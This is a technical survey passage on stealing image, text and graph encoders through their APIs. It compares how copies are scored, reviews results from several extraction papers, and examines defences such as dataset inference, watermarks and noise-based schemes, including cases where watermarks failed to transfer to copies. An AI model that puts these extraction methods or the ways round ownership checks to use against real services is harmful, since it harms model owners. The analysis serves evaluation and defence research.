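The Cont-Steal copies made with SVHN queries agreed with their four targets on 69% to 75% of CIFAR10 labels. If the copy in this table was typical of that group, an encoder with a cosine score of 0.393 can still match its target's labels on roughly seven images in ten. After fine-tuning on a downstream task, the copy's cosine score was the same as an independent encoder's. Sha and colleagues don't report how often the fine-tuned copy's labels matched the target's, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning changed its labels as much as its vectors.

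### The limit for a copy that beats its target

Liu and colleagues report no agreement for their StolenEncoder attack, only accuracies and numbers of queries. The limits that two accuracies place on agreement still give a range for each task. These are the ranges for their target trained on STL10:

| Task | Accuracy ratio | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
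| MNIST | 100% | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 80.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | 129% | 30.5% | 83.5% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 49.5% | 99.6% |

On house numbers, the copy has its highest accuracy ratio but its lowest ceiling on agreement, 83.5%. To reach that ceiling, the copy would have to be right on every image that the target gets right. Of the 43.0% of images that the target gets wrong, the copy would have to get some right (16.5% of all images) and give the same wrong digit as the target on the rest (26.5%). If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong digits, agreement would be only about 43%. The true figure is probably between 43% and 83.5%, since both classifiers are likely to misclassify many of the same blurred or crowded photographs.

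The copies of the other two targets have similar ceilings on this task, at 84.7% for the Food101 target and 82.6% for the CIFAR10 target. A complete reproduction of the target would have had a ratio of 100%, so a ratio far from 100% in either direction, such as 129%, rules one out.

The traffic-sign result (GTSRB) is less conclusive. A near-perfect reproduction would produce a ratio of 99%, but two classifiers with these accuracies could also disagree on half of the images. The researcher could settle this without new queries or training by comparing the predictions already collected from both classifiers for every test image.

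### The distance used in training

All these attacks train the copy's embeddings to agree with the target's, but they define agreement differently. Liu and colleagues tried three distance measures in their attack and tested each copy's accuracy on traffic signs. Each cell gives the copy's accuracy, followed by its ratio to the target's.

| Distance minimised in training | STL10 target | Food101 target | CIFAR10 target |
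|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 59.11% (79%) | 61.27% (77%) | 61.07% (76%) |
| $\ell_1$ | 72.82% (97%) | 76.55% (96%) | 74.52% (92%) |
| Euclidean ($\ell_2$) | 74.57% (99%) | 78.12% (98%) | 79.43% (98%) |

Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance raised accuracy by 15 to 18 points for all three targets, so the definition of agreement affected the result in this attack. Euclidean distance also gave higher accuracy than $\ell_1$ distance for every target, but by less than two points for two of them and about five for the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that $\ell_1$ training leaves large errors in a few elements of the vector while matching the others exactly, whereas Euclidean training keeps every error small.

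Liu and colleagues don't report how close any of the nine copies came to its target, so this result doesn't show that closer embeddings make better copies. The copies trained with cosine distance may have matched the target's directions well and still lacked something the classifier needed, as Liu and colleagues believe. Or they may have matched the directions badly, for example because the learning rate and other settings suited Euclidean distance but not cosine distance. Measuring all three distances for every copy would separate these explanations.

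The comparison by Sha and colleagues is evidence against a general rule that the copy must learn the vectors' lengths. Cont-Steal uses only cosine similarity in its loss, yet it beat StolenEncoder by 4.6 points of accuracy with CIFAR10 queries and by 6.1 points with STL10 queries. Unlike plain cosine matching, it also compares each image with many others, which may supply information that the directions of single pairs leave out. The two papers used different tasks and classifiers, so the importance of length could also depend on the task or on whether the classifier has hidden layers.

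Some definitions of agreement produce poor copies when used as training objectives. In knowledge distillation, the thief passes both encoders' embeddings through softmax, as if they were class scores, and trains the copy to match the target's probabilities. When Liu and colleagues tried this, their copy scored 9.54% on traffic signs, compared with 79.43% for their own attack. They blame the cross-entropy loss, which suits classifiers better than encoders. Sha and colleagues trained copies with KL divergence, a closely related loss, and these did badly on both accuracy and agreement.

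### A comparison with stolen language models

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of copying a language model from its written answers. The original was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and each copy began as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 1,000 queries per attack, they measured average accuracy on six sets of questions about science, mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They also gave the original and each copy 3,000 open-ended prompts and compared the answers using BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, rescaled so that unrelated texts score about zero.

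| Attack | Average accuracy | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 |

QEDKS had the highest text similarity but came fourth in accuracy. Its lead in similarity is only 0.011, and the benchmark reports no repeated runs, so chance could explain it. Model Leeching is stronger evidence that high accuracy doesn't require high similarity, because its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the best while its similarity was far below every other attack's. This attack strips the original model's responses down to the answer before training, so the copy can learn to answer correctly without learning to write like the original.

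Accuracy and similarity can also move in opposite directions as the number of queries grows. When the researchers increased the number of queries for SODA from 1,000 to 10,000, accuracy rose slightly, from 61.12% to 61.44%, but similarity fell from 0.338 to 0.159. The copy had become repetitive, and the share of repeated four-word sequences in its answers rose from 12% to 41%. Five of the six tests use multiple-choice questions, which can't reveal this repetition because the copy only has to give the correct option the highest probability, not write an answer.

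With another pair of models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from one with 72 billion. Of the three attacks tested, QEDKS ranked first on both measures, with 63.34% accuracy and a similarity of 0.142. SODA scored 57.68% and 0.043, and SeqKD scored 57.62% and −0.019.

The parallel with encoders is therefore loose. Both cases show that success on tasks and closeness of outputs can rank copies differently. But text similarity depends on wording and format as well as content, which makes it more like embedding agreement than prediction agreement. The benchmark also measured similarity and accuracy on separate prompts, so the limits that connect prediction agreement with accuracy don't apply, and the two scores can differ by more. Each copy also started as a capable model, and the attack comparison has no row for that model before training. Some of the attacks may therefore have similar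 accuracies mainly because their copies had the same starting point.

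## What a good probe score leaves untested

A new probe adapts to whatever vectors the copy returns, but some uses of an encoder don't allow this, and others depend on parts of the network that a probe never uses. A good score also doesn't show where the copy came from.

### Searching the original's stored vectors

A shop might store the target encoder's embeddings of its product photographs and then search them with a copy of the encoder. For the search to work, the copy's vector for each new photograph must be closer to the target's stored vector for the same product than to any other stored vector.

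Embedding agreement limits how reliably this works. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two encoders' embeddings of one photograph, and $\theta$ the angle with that cosine. If another product's stored vector is at an angle $\varphi$ from the right one, it could be as little as $\varphi - \theta$ from the copy's vector. The search is therefore certain to pick the right product over the other only when $\varphi > 2\theta$, which means that the cosine between the two stored vectors is below

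$$\cos 2\theta = 2c^2 - 1$$

| Cosine between copy and target | Stored vectors that can't be confused have a cosine below |
|---|---|
| 0.95 (best copy of the CIFAR10 target) | 0.81 |
| 0.78 (best copy of the ImageNet target) | 0.22 |
| 0.39 (ImageNet target copied with house numbers) | −0.70 |

The cosines reported by Dziedzic and colleagues are averages, so some photographs will have lower ones. Even if the copy's vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the original's, the shop could confuse two similar shoes whose stored vectors have a cosine of 0.9. This is the worst case, in which the copy's error points straight at the wrong shoe.

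None of the theft experiments described so far includes a search of this kind, though it would be easy to run. A researcher would store the target's embeddings of 10,000 photographs, embed slightly altered versions with the copy, and count how often the original photograph is among the ten nearest. An independent encoder should succeed by chance about 0.1% of the time.

### Shared errors and weaknesses

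Accuracy doesn't reveal which images a classifier gets wrong. A more direct measure is the share of the target's errors that the copy repeats:

$$\frac{\text{images where both give the same wrong label}}{\text{images where the target is wrong}}$$

Suppose the target misclassifies 1,300 images and the copy gives the same wrong label on 600 of them, or 46%. This figure needs a baseline too, because independent encoders also fail on blurred or ambiguous photographs. If an independent encoder repeats 40% of the target's errors, the theft explains very little of the 46%.

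Sha and colleagues tested whether a copy shares its target's weaknesses by using the copy to make adversarial examples and giving them to the target's classifier. For comparison, they made other examples with an unrelated network trained on house numbers. The task was STL10, and the table shows accuracy on the adversarial examples for three standard ways of making them.

| Method | Copy | Target, examples made on the copy | Target, examples made on the unrelated network |
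|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.7% | 13.1% | 19.4% |
| BIM | 5.4% | 19.2% | 23.5% |
| PGD | 9.2% | 20.3% | 24.6% |

With every method, adversarial examples made on the copy lowered the target's accuracy by only 4 to 6 points more than those made on the unrelated network. In another of the paper's experiments, a target of the same kind scored 73.4% on unaltered STL10 images. If that figure applies here, the PGD examples made on the copy removed 53 points of accuracy and those made on the unrelated network removed 49, so most of the damage didn't depend on the theft.

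Even the small advantage may not come from copying. The copy and its classifier were trained on STL10 images, whereas the unrelated network was trained only on digits. An independent encoder with a classifier for STL10 would be a fairer comparison. I still expect equally accurate encoders to have some weaknesses of their own. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* relies on the observation that, for any encoder, some inputs look different from one another but have similar embeddings only under that encoder.

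### Fine-tuning and tasks that depend on location

A probe's score depends only on the encoder's outputs, but two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to fine-tuning, which changes their weights. For example, suppose two networks each multiply an input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. One has $a = b = 1$ and the other has $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, so both return the input unchanged and no probe could distinguish them. A small step of gradient descent changes the product $ab$ by an amount proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first network and 4.25 for the second, so the second learns about twice as fast at the start.

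Segmentation, which labels every pixel, raises another problem. A ResNet, the usual design in these experiments, first produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and then averages them to get the embedding. With $P$ regions and vectors $h_p(x)$,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} h_p(x)$$

The thief sees only the embedding, which is the average of the vectors for the image's regions. Suppose one element of each vector responds to dogs, and a photograph has four regions with a dog in the first. The values (4, 0, 0, 0) locate the dog and the values (1, 1, 1, 1) don't, but both average 1. A copy could therefore match the embedding perfectly and be useless for finding the dog's outline. It may well do better in practice, because each region's vector depends mostly on the pixels in and around that region, but the probe score doesn't show whether it does.

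These tasks matter to people who use encoders. *SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022), a paper on marking encoders so that their owners can recognise copies, cites work in which self-supervised training beat supervised training on seven tasks, including segmentation and object detection. Yet the theft papers score their copies almost entirely on image classification. The satellite-image comparison by Lehmann and colleagues suggests that this could affect the results. For segmentation, about 15% of pairs changed order when the encoders were fine-tuned instead of frozen. A researcher who holds the target's weights could fine-tune the target, the copy and an independent encoder on the same labels and compare all three.

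### Why equal accuracy doesn't prove theft

Independent encoders can match each other's accuracy, especially on easy tasks. Cong and colleagues downloaded public encoders trained on ImageNet with two methods, SimCLR and BYOL. Classifiers built on the two encoders both scored 97.4% on handwritten digits, but 78.3% and 94.8% on STL10.

A matching probe score is evidence of theft only to the extent that it is more likely under theft than under independent training. Suppose 90% of copies and 60% of independently trained encoders score within two points of the target on some task. A match then multiplies the odds of theft by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$. If the odds were one to four beforehand, they rise to three to eight, so theft is still less likely than not.

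Ownership tests therefore check for something that independent training is unlikely to produce, such as a high cosine similarity between the two encoders' outputs. Dataset inference checks for traces of the owner's private training data, and watermarking checks for a behaviour that the owner deliberately added.

### Dataset inference

An encoder treats the images it learned from slightly differently from new ones. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that a copy inherits this difference through the target's embeddings, even if the thief never sees the private images. Their test needs an arbitrator, such as a law-enforcement body, who can see the private data and run every encoder involved. It works as follows:

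1. The owner supplies private training images and some unseen images from the same source.
2. The arbitrator splits the training images into two parts, $A$ and $B$, and runs the suspect encoder on $A$.
3. The arbitrator fits a Gaussian mixture to these embeddings. This model describes their distribution as a set of overlapping clouds and gives a density $q(h)$, which is high where embeddings are common.
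4. The arbitrator runs the same encoder on $B$ and on the unseen images $N$, and calculates the average log-likelihood of each set:

$$u_B = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \log q(f(x)), \qquad u_N = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \log q(f(x))$$

5. A t-test then checks whether $u_B$ exceeds $u_N$ by more than chance would explain. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the encoder treated both sets alike. Below 0.05, the arbitrator concludes that the encoder was stolen. Above it, the test is inconclusive and doesn't clear the suspect.

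The number of images matters because the effect on each one is tiny. Suppose the average log-likelihoods of the two sets differ by 0.02 and individual values have a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 images in each set, the standard error of the difference is 0.045 and the p-value is about 0.33. With 20,000 in each, the standard error is 0.01 and the p-value is about 0.02.

Dziedzic and colleagues ran the test on three targets. Each p-value is the average of three trials, so one weak trial can dominate it.

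| Encoder tested | CIFAR10 target | SVHN target | ImageNet target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | $6 \times 10^{-82}$ | $3 \times 10^{-125}$ | $6 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Copy made with SVHN queries | 0.040 | $6 \times 10^{-41}$ | 0.0003 |
| Copy made with CIFAR10 queries | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Copy made with STL10 queries | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Copy made with ImageNet queries | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.00003 |
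| Independent encoder trained on CIFAR100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Independent encoder trained on SVHN (CIFAR10 for the SVHN target) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The 0.05 threshold classifies all eighteen copies and independent encoders correctly, but some p-values are close to it, with one copy at 0.040 and one independent encoder at 0.08. The smallest p-value for each target's copies comes from queries drawn from the target's own training dataset. Those copies may have been trained on some of the test images, so part of the signal could come from the thief's own training rather than from the target.

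Reordering the elements of a copy's embeddings hardly affects the test result, because the arbitrator fits the mixture to the suspect's own vectors without aligning them with the target's. For one copy of the CIFAR10 target, reordering changed the p-value only from $9 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, whereas it reduces cosine similarity to about zero.

Dziedzic and colleagues also report that p-values fall, though unevenly, as the thief makes more queries. For copies of the ImageNet target made with CIFAR10 images, the p-value was 0.003 at 9,000 queries, 0.09 at 30,000 and 0.0001 at 50,000. The value they give for 10,000 queries, $9 \times 10^{-21}$, looks like a misprint because it is smaller than the target's own. The test can also miss a fairly close copy. A copy made with 50,000 queries of STL10 images had a cosine similarity of 0.52 to the target but an inconclusive p-value of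 0.06.

The unseen images must also come from the same distribution as the private ones. Otherwise, one set could score as more typical than the other under an encoder that was not stolen, for reasons unrelated to training. The standard training and test images of SVHN differ in distribution, so Dziedzic and colleagues merged them and split them again at random.

A low p-value shows that an encoder carries traces of the private data, which isn't quite proof that someone copied the target. An encoder trained directly on the same images would probably carry the same traces. That is incriminating if the images are private, but anyone can train on ImageNet. The independent encoders in the table were all trained on other datasets, so the experiment doesn't test this case.

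Sha and colleagues conclude that their own copies escape dataset inference. But their evidence is mutual information and cosine scores, with no p-values, so it doesn't bear directly on the test described here.

### Watermarks

An owner watermarks an encoder by training it to respond in an unusual way to images that contain a secret pattern, called the trigger. The watermark rate is the share of trigger images that produce this response. Sha and colleagues watermarked a target trained on CIFAR10, copied it, and measured accuracy and watermark rate. Each cell lists the figures for the target, the copy, and an encoder without a watermark, in that order.

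| Task | Accuracy | Watermark rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 86.4% / 76.9% / 87.1% | 99.8% / 13.0% / 9.5% |
| STL10 | 72.1% / 70.2% / 73.3% | 99.9% / 3.4% / 11.1% |
| SVHN | 50.1% / 53.5% / 49.2% | 99.9% / 30.3% / 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.7% / 81.3% / 85.0% | 99.9% / 6.1% / 9.9% |

On CIFAR10, the copy kept 89% of the target's accuracy, but its watermark rate was close to the unmarked encoder's, so an owner who relied on the watermark would have had almost no evidence of theft. The unmarked encoder's rates are near 10% because each task has ten classes and the watermark response is one particular label, which some images receive by chance.

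Sha and colleagues say that the copy's rates are similar to the unmarked encoder's. This is less convincing for house numbers (SVHN), where the copy's rate is three times as high, but on STL10 and Fashion-MNIST the copy's rate is lower. With only one unmarked encoder per task, we cannot tell whether the copy's 30.3% on SVHN is a trace of the watermark or ordinary variation between encoders.

Cong and colleagues designed SSLGuard, a watermark that needs no downstream task. The owner picks a secret vector of 256 numbers and trains a small network, the decoder, to turn the watermarked encoder's embeddings of trigger images into vectors close to the secret one. The watermark rate is the share of images for which the cosine between the decoder's output and the secret vector exceeds 0.5. Cosines between random vectors of 256 numbers have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{256} = 0.06$, so a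 random vector would almost never pass. Three unmarked encoders had a rate of 0%, and so did watermarked encoders checked with another encoder's key.

In SSLGuard, the owner also makes a practice copy of the encoder while adding the watermark, and adjusts the trigger and decoder until they work on that copy too. Cong and colleagues then simulated three thefts, and the stolen copies had watermark rates between 90% and 100%. Without the practice copy, those rates fell to 0%. The table gives the accuracy results for the encoder trained with BYOL, measured with a classifier that has hidden layers.

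| Encoder | STL10 | CIFAR10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Watermark rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked target | 94.0% | 85.7% | 89.4% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Copy, owner used a practice copy | 93.8% | 79.1% | 83.0% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Copy, owner used no practice copy | 94.5% | 73.5% | 84.3% | 92.6% | 0% |

The two stolen encoders have similar accuracy on three of the four tasks but opposite watermark results, so the probe score gives almost no information about whether a watermark survived. The high rates come from favourable conditions, because all three thefts used images from STL10, as the owner's practice copy did. They are weaker evidence about thefts unlike that practice copy.

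### Judging a defence by two scores

Watermarks and dataset inference help an owner after a theft. Other defences alter the embeddings to make copies worse, which also affects paying customers. Researchers therefore report two probe scores, one for a customer who trains a probe on the altered embeddings and one for a copy of the encoder trained on them. A good defence lowers the copy's score while keeping the customer's high.

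Sha and colleagues tested the simplest such defence, adding random noise to every embedding, with STL10 as both query set and downstream task.

| | No noise | Heaviest noise | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer using the target | 73.4% | 9.8% | 63.6 |
| Thief using the copy | 72.9% | 41.0% | 31.9 |

The noise reduced the customer's accuracy by twice as much as the thief's and left the service no better than guessing. The copy's accuracy alone would not show this, and the ratio of the copy's accuracy to the service's would rise from 99% to 418%.

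Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, propose noise that depends on the customer's behaviour. They expect a customer with one task to need embeddings from a small part of the space, while a thief needs embeddings from all over it. B4B divides the space into 4,096 buckets and tracks the share $E$ that each account has filled. The standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma = \lambda\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)^{E/\beta} - 1\right]$$

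With their settings ($\lambda = 10^{-6}$, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$), an account that has filled 30% of the buckets gets noise of 0.0002, one at 60% gets 0.03, and one at 80% gets 1. In their tests, ordinary downstream datasets filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while about 100,000 ImageNet queries filled 80%. The table gives linear probe scores for the case where the target was trained on ImageNet and the thief made 100,000 ImageNet queries.

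| User | Defence | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | None | 90.4% | 95.1% | 75.5% | 91.2% |
| Customer | B4B | 90.2% | 95.1% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Thief | None | 68.1% | 63.1% | 61.5% | 89.0% |
| Thief | B4B | 12.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 69.6% |

The customer's scores drop by at most about half a point, while the copy scores close to chance on three tasks. The copy still scores 69.6% on Fashion-MNIST, but that is an easy task.

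The customer's score needs as much scrutiny as the thief's, because each of the four customers in this test had one narrow task with ten classes. The published scores don't cover a customer who wants to search a large and varied collection of photographs. Such a customer might fill as many buckets as a thief and receive the same noise.

### Different vectors for every customer

B4B also transforms each account's embeddings differently, for instance by reordering the elements, padding them with constants or applying an affine map (a linear map plus a constant vector), to stop a thief from simply pooling vectors collected through several accounts. A newly trained probe can undo these changes almost entirely, as expected from its invariance to linear maps. On CIFAR10, without noise, Dubiński and colleagues measured a probe accuracy of 90.41% with the original embeddings, 90.24% after an affine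 map and 90.40% after padding and reordering. Turning the embeddings into strings of zeros and ones lowered accuracy to 88.78%, but made it hardest to convert one account's vectors into another's.

Other measures give quite different results. Suppose the target's embedding of a photograph is (3, 1, 2), but one account receives (1, 3, 2) and another receives (2, 1, 3).

| Measure | Likely effect of the transformation |
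|---|---|
| New probe trained within one account | Almost none |
| Probe trained on one account's vectors and used on another's | Usually fails |
| Cosine between two accounts' vectors | Falls to about zero after centring and reordering |
| Mutual information score | Hardly changes with reordering |
| Search across two accounts' stored vectors | Fails |
| Search within one account | Unchanged by reordering, but stretching can change the results |

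The last row matters to honest customers because an affine map that stretches one element more than the others can stop two products from being neighbours, and a probe score wouldn't reveal it. Dubiński and colleagues measure the customer's benefit only through linear classifiers, so their figures don't show whether similarity search works as well as before.

A thief with one account trains his copy on vectors transformed for that account, so comparing the copy with the untransformed target could give a cosine similarity near zero even if the copy reproduced those vectors perfectly. To check a suspect copy, the owner would have to apply each account's transformation to the target's vectors and compare the copy with each result. In principle, a match would also show which account the thief had used.

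## Text, graph and image-text encoders

Besides classifying images, people use embeddings to search text documents and find sentences with similar meanings. For these tasks they usually compare the vectors directly, without training a classifier. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, names the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) as the main framework for comparing text encoders. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) counts 56 datasets in MTEB, of which only the 12 for classification need a linear probe. The table combines these counts with the scoring rules listed in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026).

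| Task | Datasets | Use of the embeddings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 15 | Rank documents by similarity to a query | nDCG |
| Classification | 12 | Train a linear probe | Accuracy |
| Clustering | 11 | Group texts with k-means, which uses distances | V-measure |
| Semantic similarity | 10 | Compare cosines with human ratings | Spearman correlation |
| Reranking | 4 | Reorder a short list of texts for a query | Mean average precision |
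| Pair classification | 3 | Label pairs of texts by their cosine | Average precision |
| Summarization | 1 | Compare cosines with human ratings of summaries | Spearman correlation |

The other 44 datasets are sensitive to changes in the embeddings that a new probe can undo. Suppose a query has the embedding (3, 1) and two documents have (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosines with the query are 0.95 and 0.89, so the first document ranks higher. If a copy doubles the second number in every vector, the cosines become 0.83 and 0.87 and the order reverses. An unpenalised linear probe trained on the copy would do as well as one trained on the original. Rotating all the vectors doesn't change the ranking, as long as the copy encodes both the query and the documents.

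Some benchmarks don't use linear probes. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) has 37 tasks and classifies texts by their nearest neighbours, so even its classification scores depend on distances between vectors. Its search collections contain only 82 to 415 documents, which would make it an easy test for a copied encoder. In a collection of millions, many more documents lie close to the right one, so a small error in the copy's vectors is more likely to put a wrong document first.

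### Scoring searches and similarity

The usual score for a search is nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the document at rank $i$, and $Z$ is the sum for the best possible order. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 below that. A random order in a large collection scores about zero, so the score needs little correction for guessing. Recall@100 is the share of relevant documents that appear in the first hundred results.

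For semantic similarity, people rate how close pairs of sentences are in meaning, and the researcher compares their ranking of the pairs with the encoder's. A Spearman correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical. Like two accuracies, two such scores only loosely limit how far the encoders agree with each other. If the target's correlation with the human ratings is $a$ and the copy's is $b$, the correlation between the two encoders lies within

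$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

When both encoders score 0.8, the correlation between them can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. A researcher can measure it directly, without human ratings, by correlating the two encoders' cosines over the same pairs.

### Copies of text encoders

In *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) report copying sentence encoders with as few as one query for every 40 of the target's training examples. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) write in *Can't Hide Behind the API* that the targets were language models fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and that the test was SentEval, an older benchmark of classification and sentence similarity. They consider SentEval too easy and object that the study assumed a thief who knows the target's architecture and training data.

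Tamber and colleagues copied two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, and tested the copies on search. They trained the copies, which were based on the public language model BERT, to maximise the cosine similarity between their vectors and the target's on 8.7 million queries and passages from MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches. The embeddings cost about \$88 from OpenAI or \$68 from Cohere, and training the larger copy cost about \$198.

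They searched the target's stored vectors with the copy's vectors, a test missing from the image experiments. The table gives nDCG@10 (times 100) for the larger copies. TREC-DL consists of searches in MS MARCO itself, while the BEIR score is an average over 17 collections on other subjects, such as medicine and finance.

| Encoder used | Cohere, TREC-DL | Cohere, BEIR | OpenAI, TREC-DL | OpenAI, BEIR |
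|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for queries and passages | 71.1 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Copy for queries, target for passages | 71.2 | 51.9 | 69.1 | 47.4 |
| Target for queries, copy for passages | 71.6 | 47.3 | 69.9 | 49.7 |
| Copy for queries and passages | 71.8 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 46.7 |

Using one encoder for the queries and the other for the documents is like applying a transferred probe. A rotated copy would do well if it encoded both, but fail if mixed with the target. On BEIR, both copies did better when mixed with the target than alone, so they must have reproduced much of the target's vectors, including their coordinates.

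The success of the theft depends on what the thief wants the copy for. On BEIR, the Cohere copy reaches 89% of the target's score when used alone, and 98% when the thief already has a collection of Cohere's vectors and uses the copy only for new queries. The OpenAI copy handles queries worse than passages. Replacing the query encoder with the copy lowers the score by 5.1 points, while replacing the passage encoder lowers it by 2.8. Tamber and colleagues suggest that using the copy on only one side avoids compounding its errors, which fits the averages but doesn't explain why the weaker side differs between the two targets.

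The gap between copy and target varied widely across collections, which the averages do not show. Used alone, the Cohere copy scored 53.9 on Robust04, a set of news articles, where the target scored 54.1. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, the copy scored 70.7 and the target 89.0. Recall can also make a copy look better than nDCG does. On ArguAna, a set of arguments and counterarguments, the copy's recall@100 was 97.1% and the target's 98.2%, but their nDCG scores were 38.9 and 54.0. The copy nearly always found the right document but often ranked it too low, which matters to a user who reads only the first page of results.

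Tamber and colleagues also ran searches with the shorter vectors that their smaller copies produce before a final linear layer stretches them to the target's length. The average score on six test sets barely changed, from 55.4 to 55.3 for Cohere and from 53.3 to 53.8 for OpenAI, even though the layer needn't preserve angles and so could have changed the search results a lot.

Tamber and colleagues cite an independently trained encoder, built on the same BERT model as their smaller copies, that averaged 55.1 on MTEB's retrieval tasks. The OpenAI and Cohere targets averaged 55.4 and 55.0. The smaller copies, used alone, scored 43.5 and 45.9 on BEIR, well below their targets. These scores suggest that a thief who only wanted a good search encoder of this size might have done better without stealing one, although the MTEB and BEIR averages cover different lists of datasets and are only roughly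 comparable.

A copy can also have more than one target. Tamber and colleagues trained a copy on the two services' vectors joined end to end. It averaged 57.7 on six test sets, compared with 56.7 and 55.0 for copies of Cohere and OpenAI alone. They write that this copy often beats either service, but it beat both on only one of the six sets, and both services have higher averages (59.1 and 60.2). The usefulness of such a copy is easy to measure, but its fidelity is hard to measure unless the researcher specifies which target she means.

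A single service may need several comparisons. *MMTEB* (2025), a multilingual extension of MTEB, lets an encoder treat queries and documents differently, and Cohere's service has separate settings for queries, documents, classification and clustering. Researchers measuring embedding agreement have to use the same setting throughout. A copy trained on search queries and documents may not reproduce the service's classification vectors.

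### Zero-shot classification

Some encoders can classify inputs without any labelled examples by comparing an input's embedding with embeddings of text, which is called zero-shot classification. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) copied one such encoder, GraphCLIP. Its inputs are graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations. GraphCLIP's developers trained it to embed each node close to the embedding of the node's written description, which came from a public text encoder that they kept fixed.

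To classify a paper by subject, the user writes a sentence for each subject, such as "a paper about deep learning". If $z_k$ is the text encoder's vector for sentence $k$, the predicted class is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k\ \cos\big(f(x), z_k\big)$$

Zero-shot classification works like a transferred probe whose weights are the text vectors. These weights stay fixed when a copy is tested, so a copy that returned the target's numbers in a different order would fail, even though a new probe trained on the copy could adjust to the new order. A good zero-shot score therefore shows that the copy's vectors still line up with the text vectors, but only along the differences between the vectors for the chosen sentences.

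Xu and colleagues give a condition under which the copy keeps the target's labels. They assume that the copy's vectors lie within $\varepsilon$ of the target's for every queried node, and that every new node lies within $\varepsilon$ of some queried node under both encoders. The two vectors for a new node are then less than $3\varepsilon$ apart. The limit for a transferred probe applies with the text vectors as weights, so a small $\varepsilon$ preserves clear decisions but not necessarily close ones. In their main experiment, agreement ranged from 68% to 94%, although Xu and colleagues describe it as near-perfect and the measured distance as approximately zero.

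### Accuracy and fidelity of the graph copies

Xu and colleagues trained three small networks to minimise the squared distance to GraphCLIP's normalised vectors. They tested each network on seven datasets that were not among the training graphs, and report accuracy and fidelity, their term for prediction agreement. In another version, the thief knew the features of only 10% of the nodes (1% in the largest graph) and filled in the rest by averaging over neighbours. The table gives averages over the seven datasets. The target's average accuracy is 62.4%.

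| Design of the copy | Parameters | Accuracy / fidelity, full data | Accuracy / fidelity, partly filled-in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS (like the target) | 11.1 million | 58.1% / 85.8% | 61.4% / 90.4% |
| GAT | 2.9 million | 62.0% / 83.0% | 61.7% / 84.2% |
| GCN | 1.0 million | 61.8% / 80.2% | 62.6% / 82.2% |

The target has 128 million parameters and took 56 hours to train, while the GAT copy took just over two minutes. Xu and colleagues report that this copy loses an average of 0.15 percentage points of accuracy, but their results for the seven datasets give an average loss of 0.44. An error of about two points in one of the seven figures would explain the difference, and the loss is small either way.

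In both experiments, the GPS copy agreed with the target most often but was the least accurate. With partly filled-in data, ranking the three designs by agreement reverses their ranking by accuracy, although the accuracies are within 1.3 points of each other. Oddly, the GPS copy did better on both measures with less information. Its accuracy with the full data may reflect a poor training run, but the published tables have no error bars to help check this.

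The contrast between agreement and accuracy is clearest on Cora, a citation network. The GPS and GAT copies agreed with the target almost equally often, on 82.5% and 83.2% of test nodes, but their accuracies were 57.7% and 68.5%, compared with 64.9% for the target. With about 812 test nodes, the sampling error on the accuracy gap between the copies is at most about two points. On nodes where a copy and the target disagreed, the GPS copy was right less often than the target, while the GAT copy was right more often.

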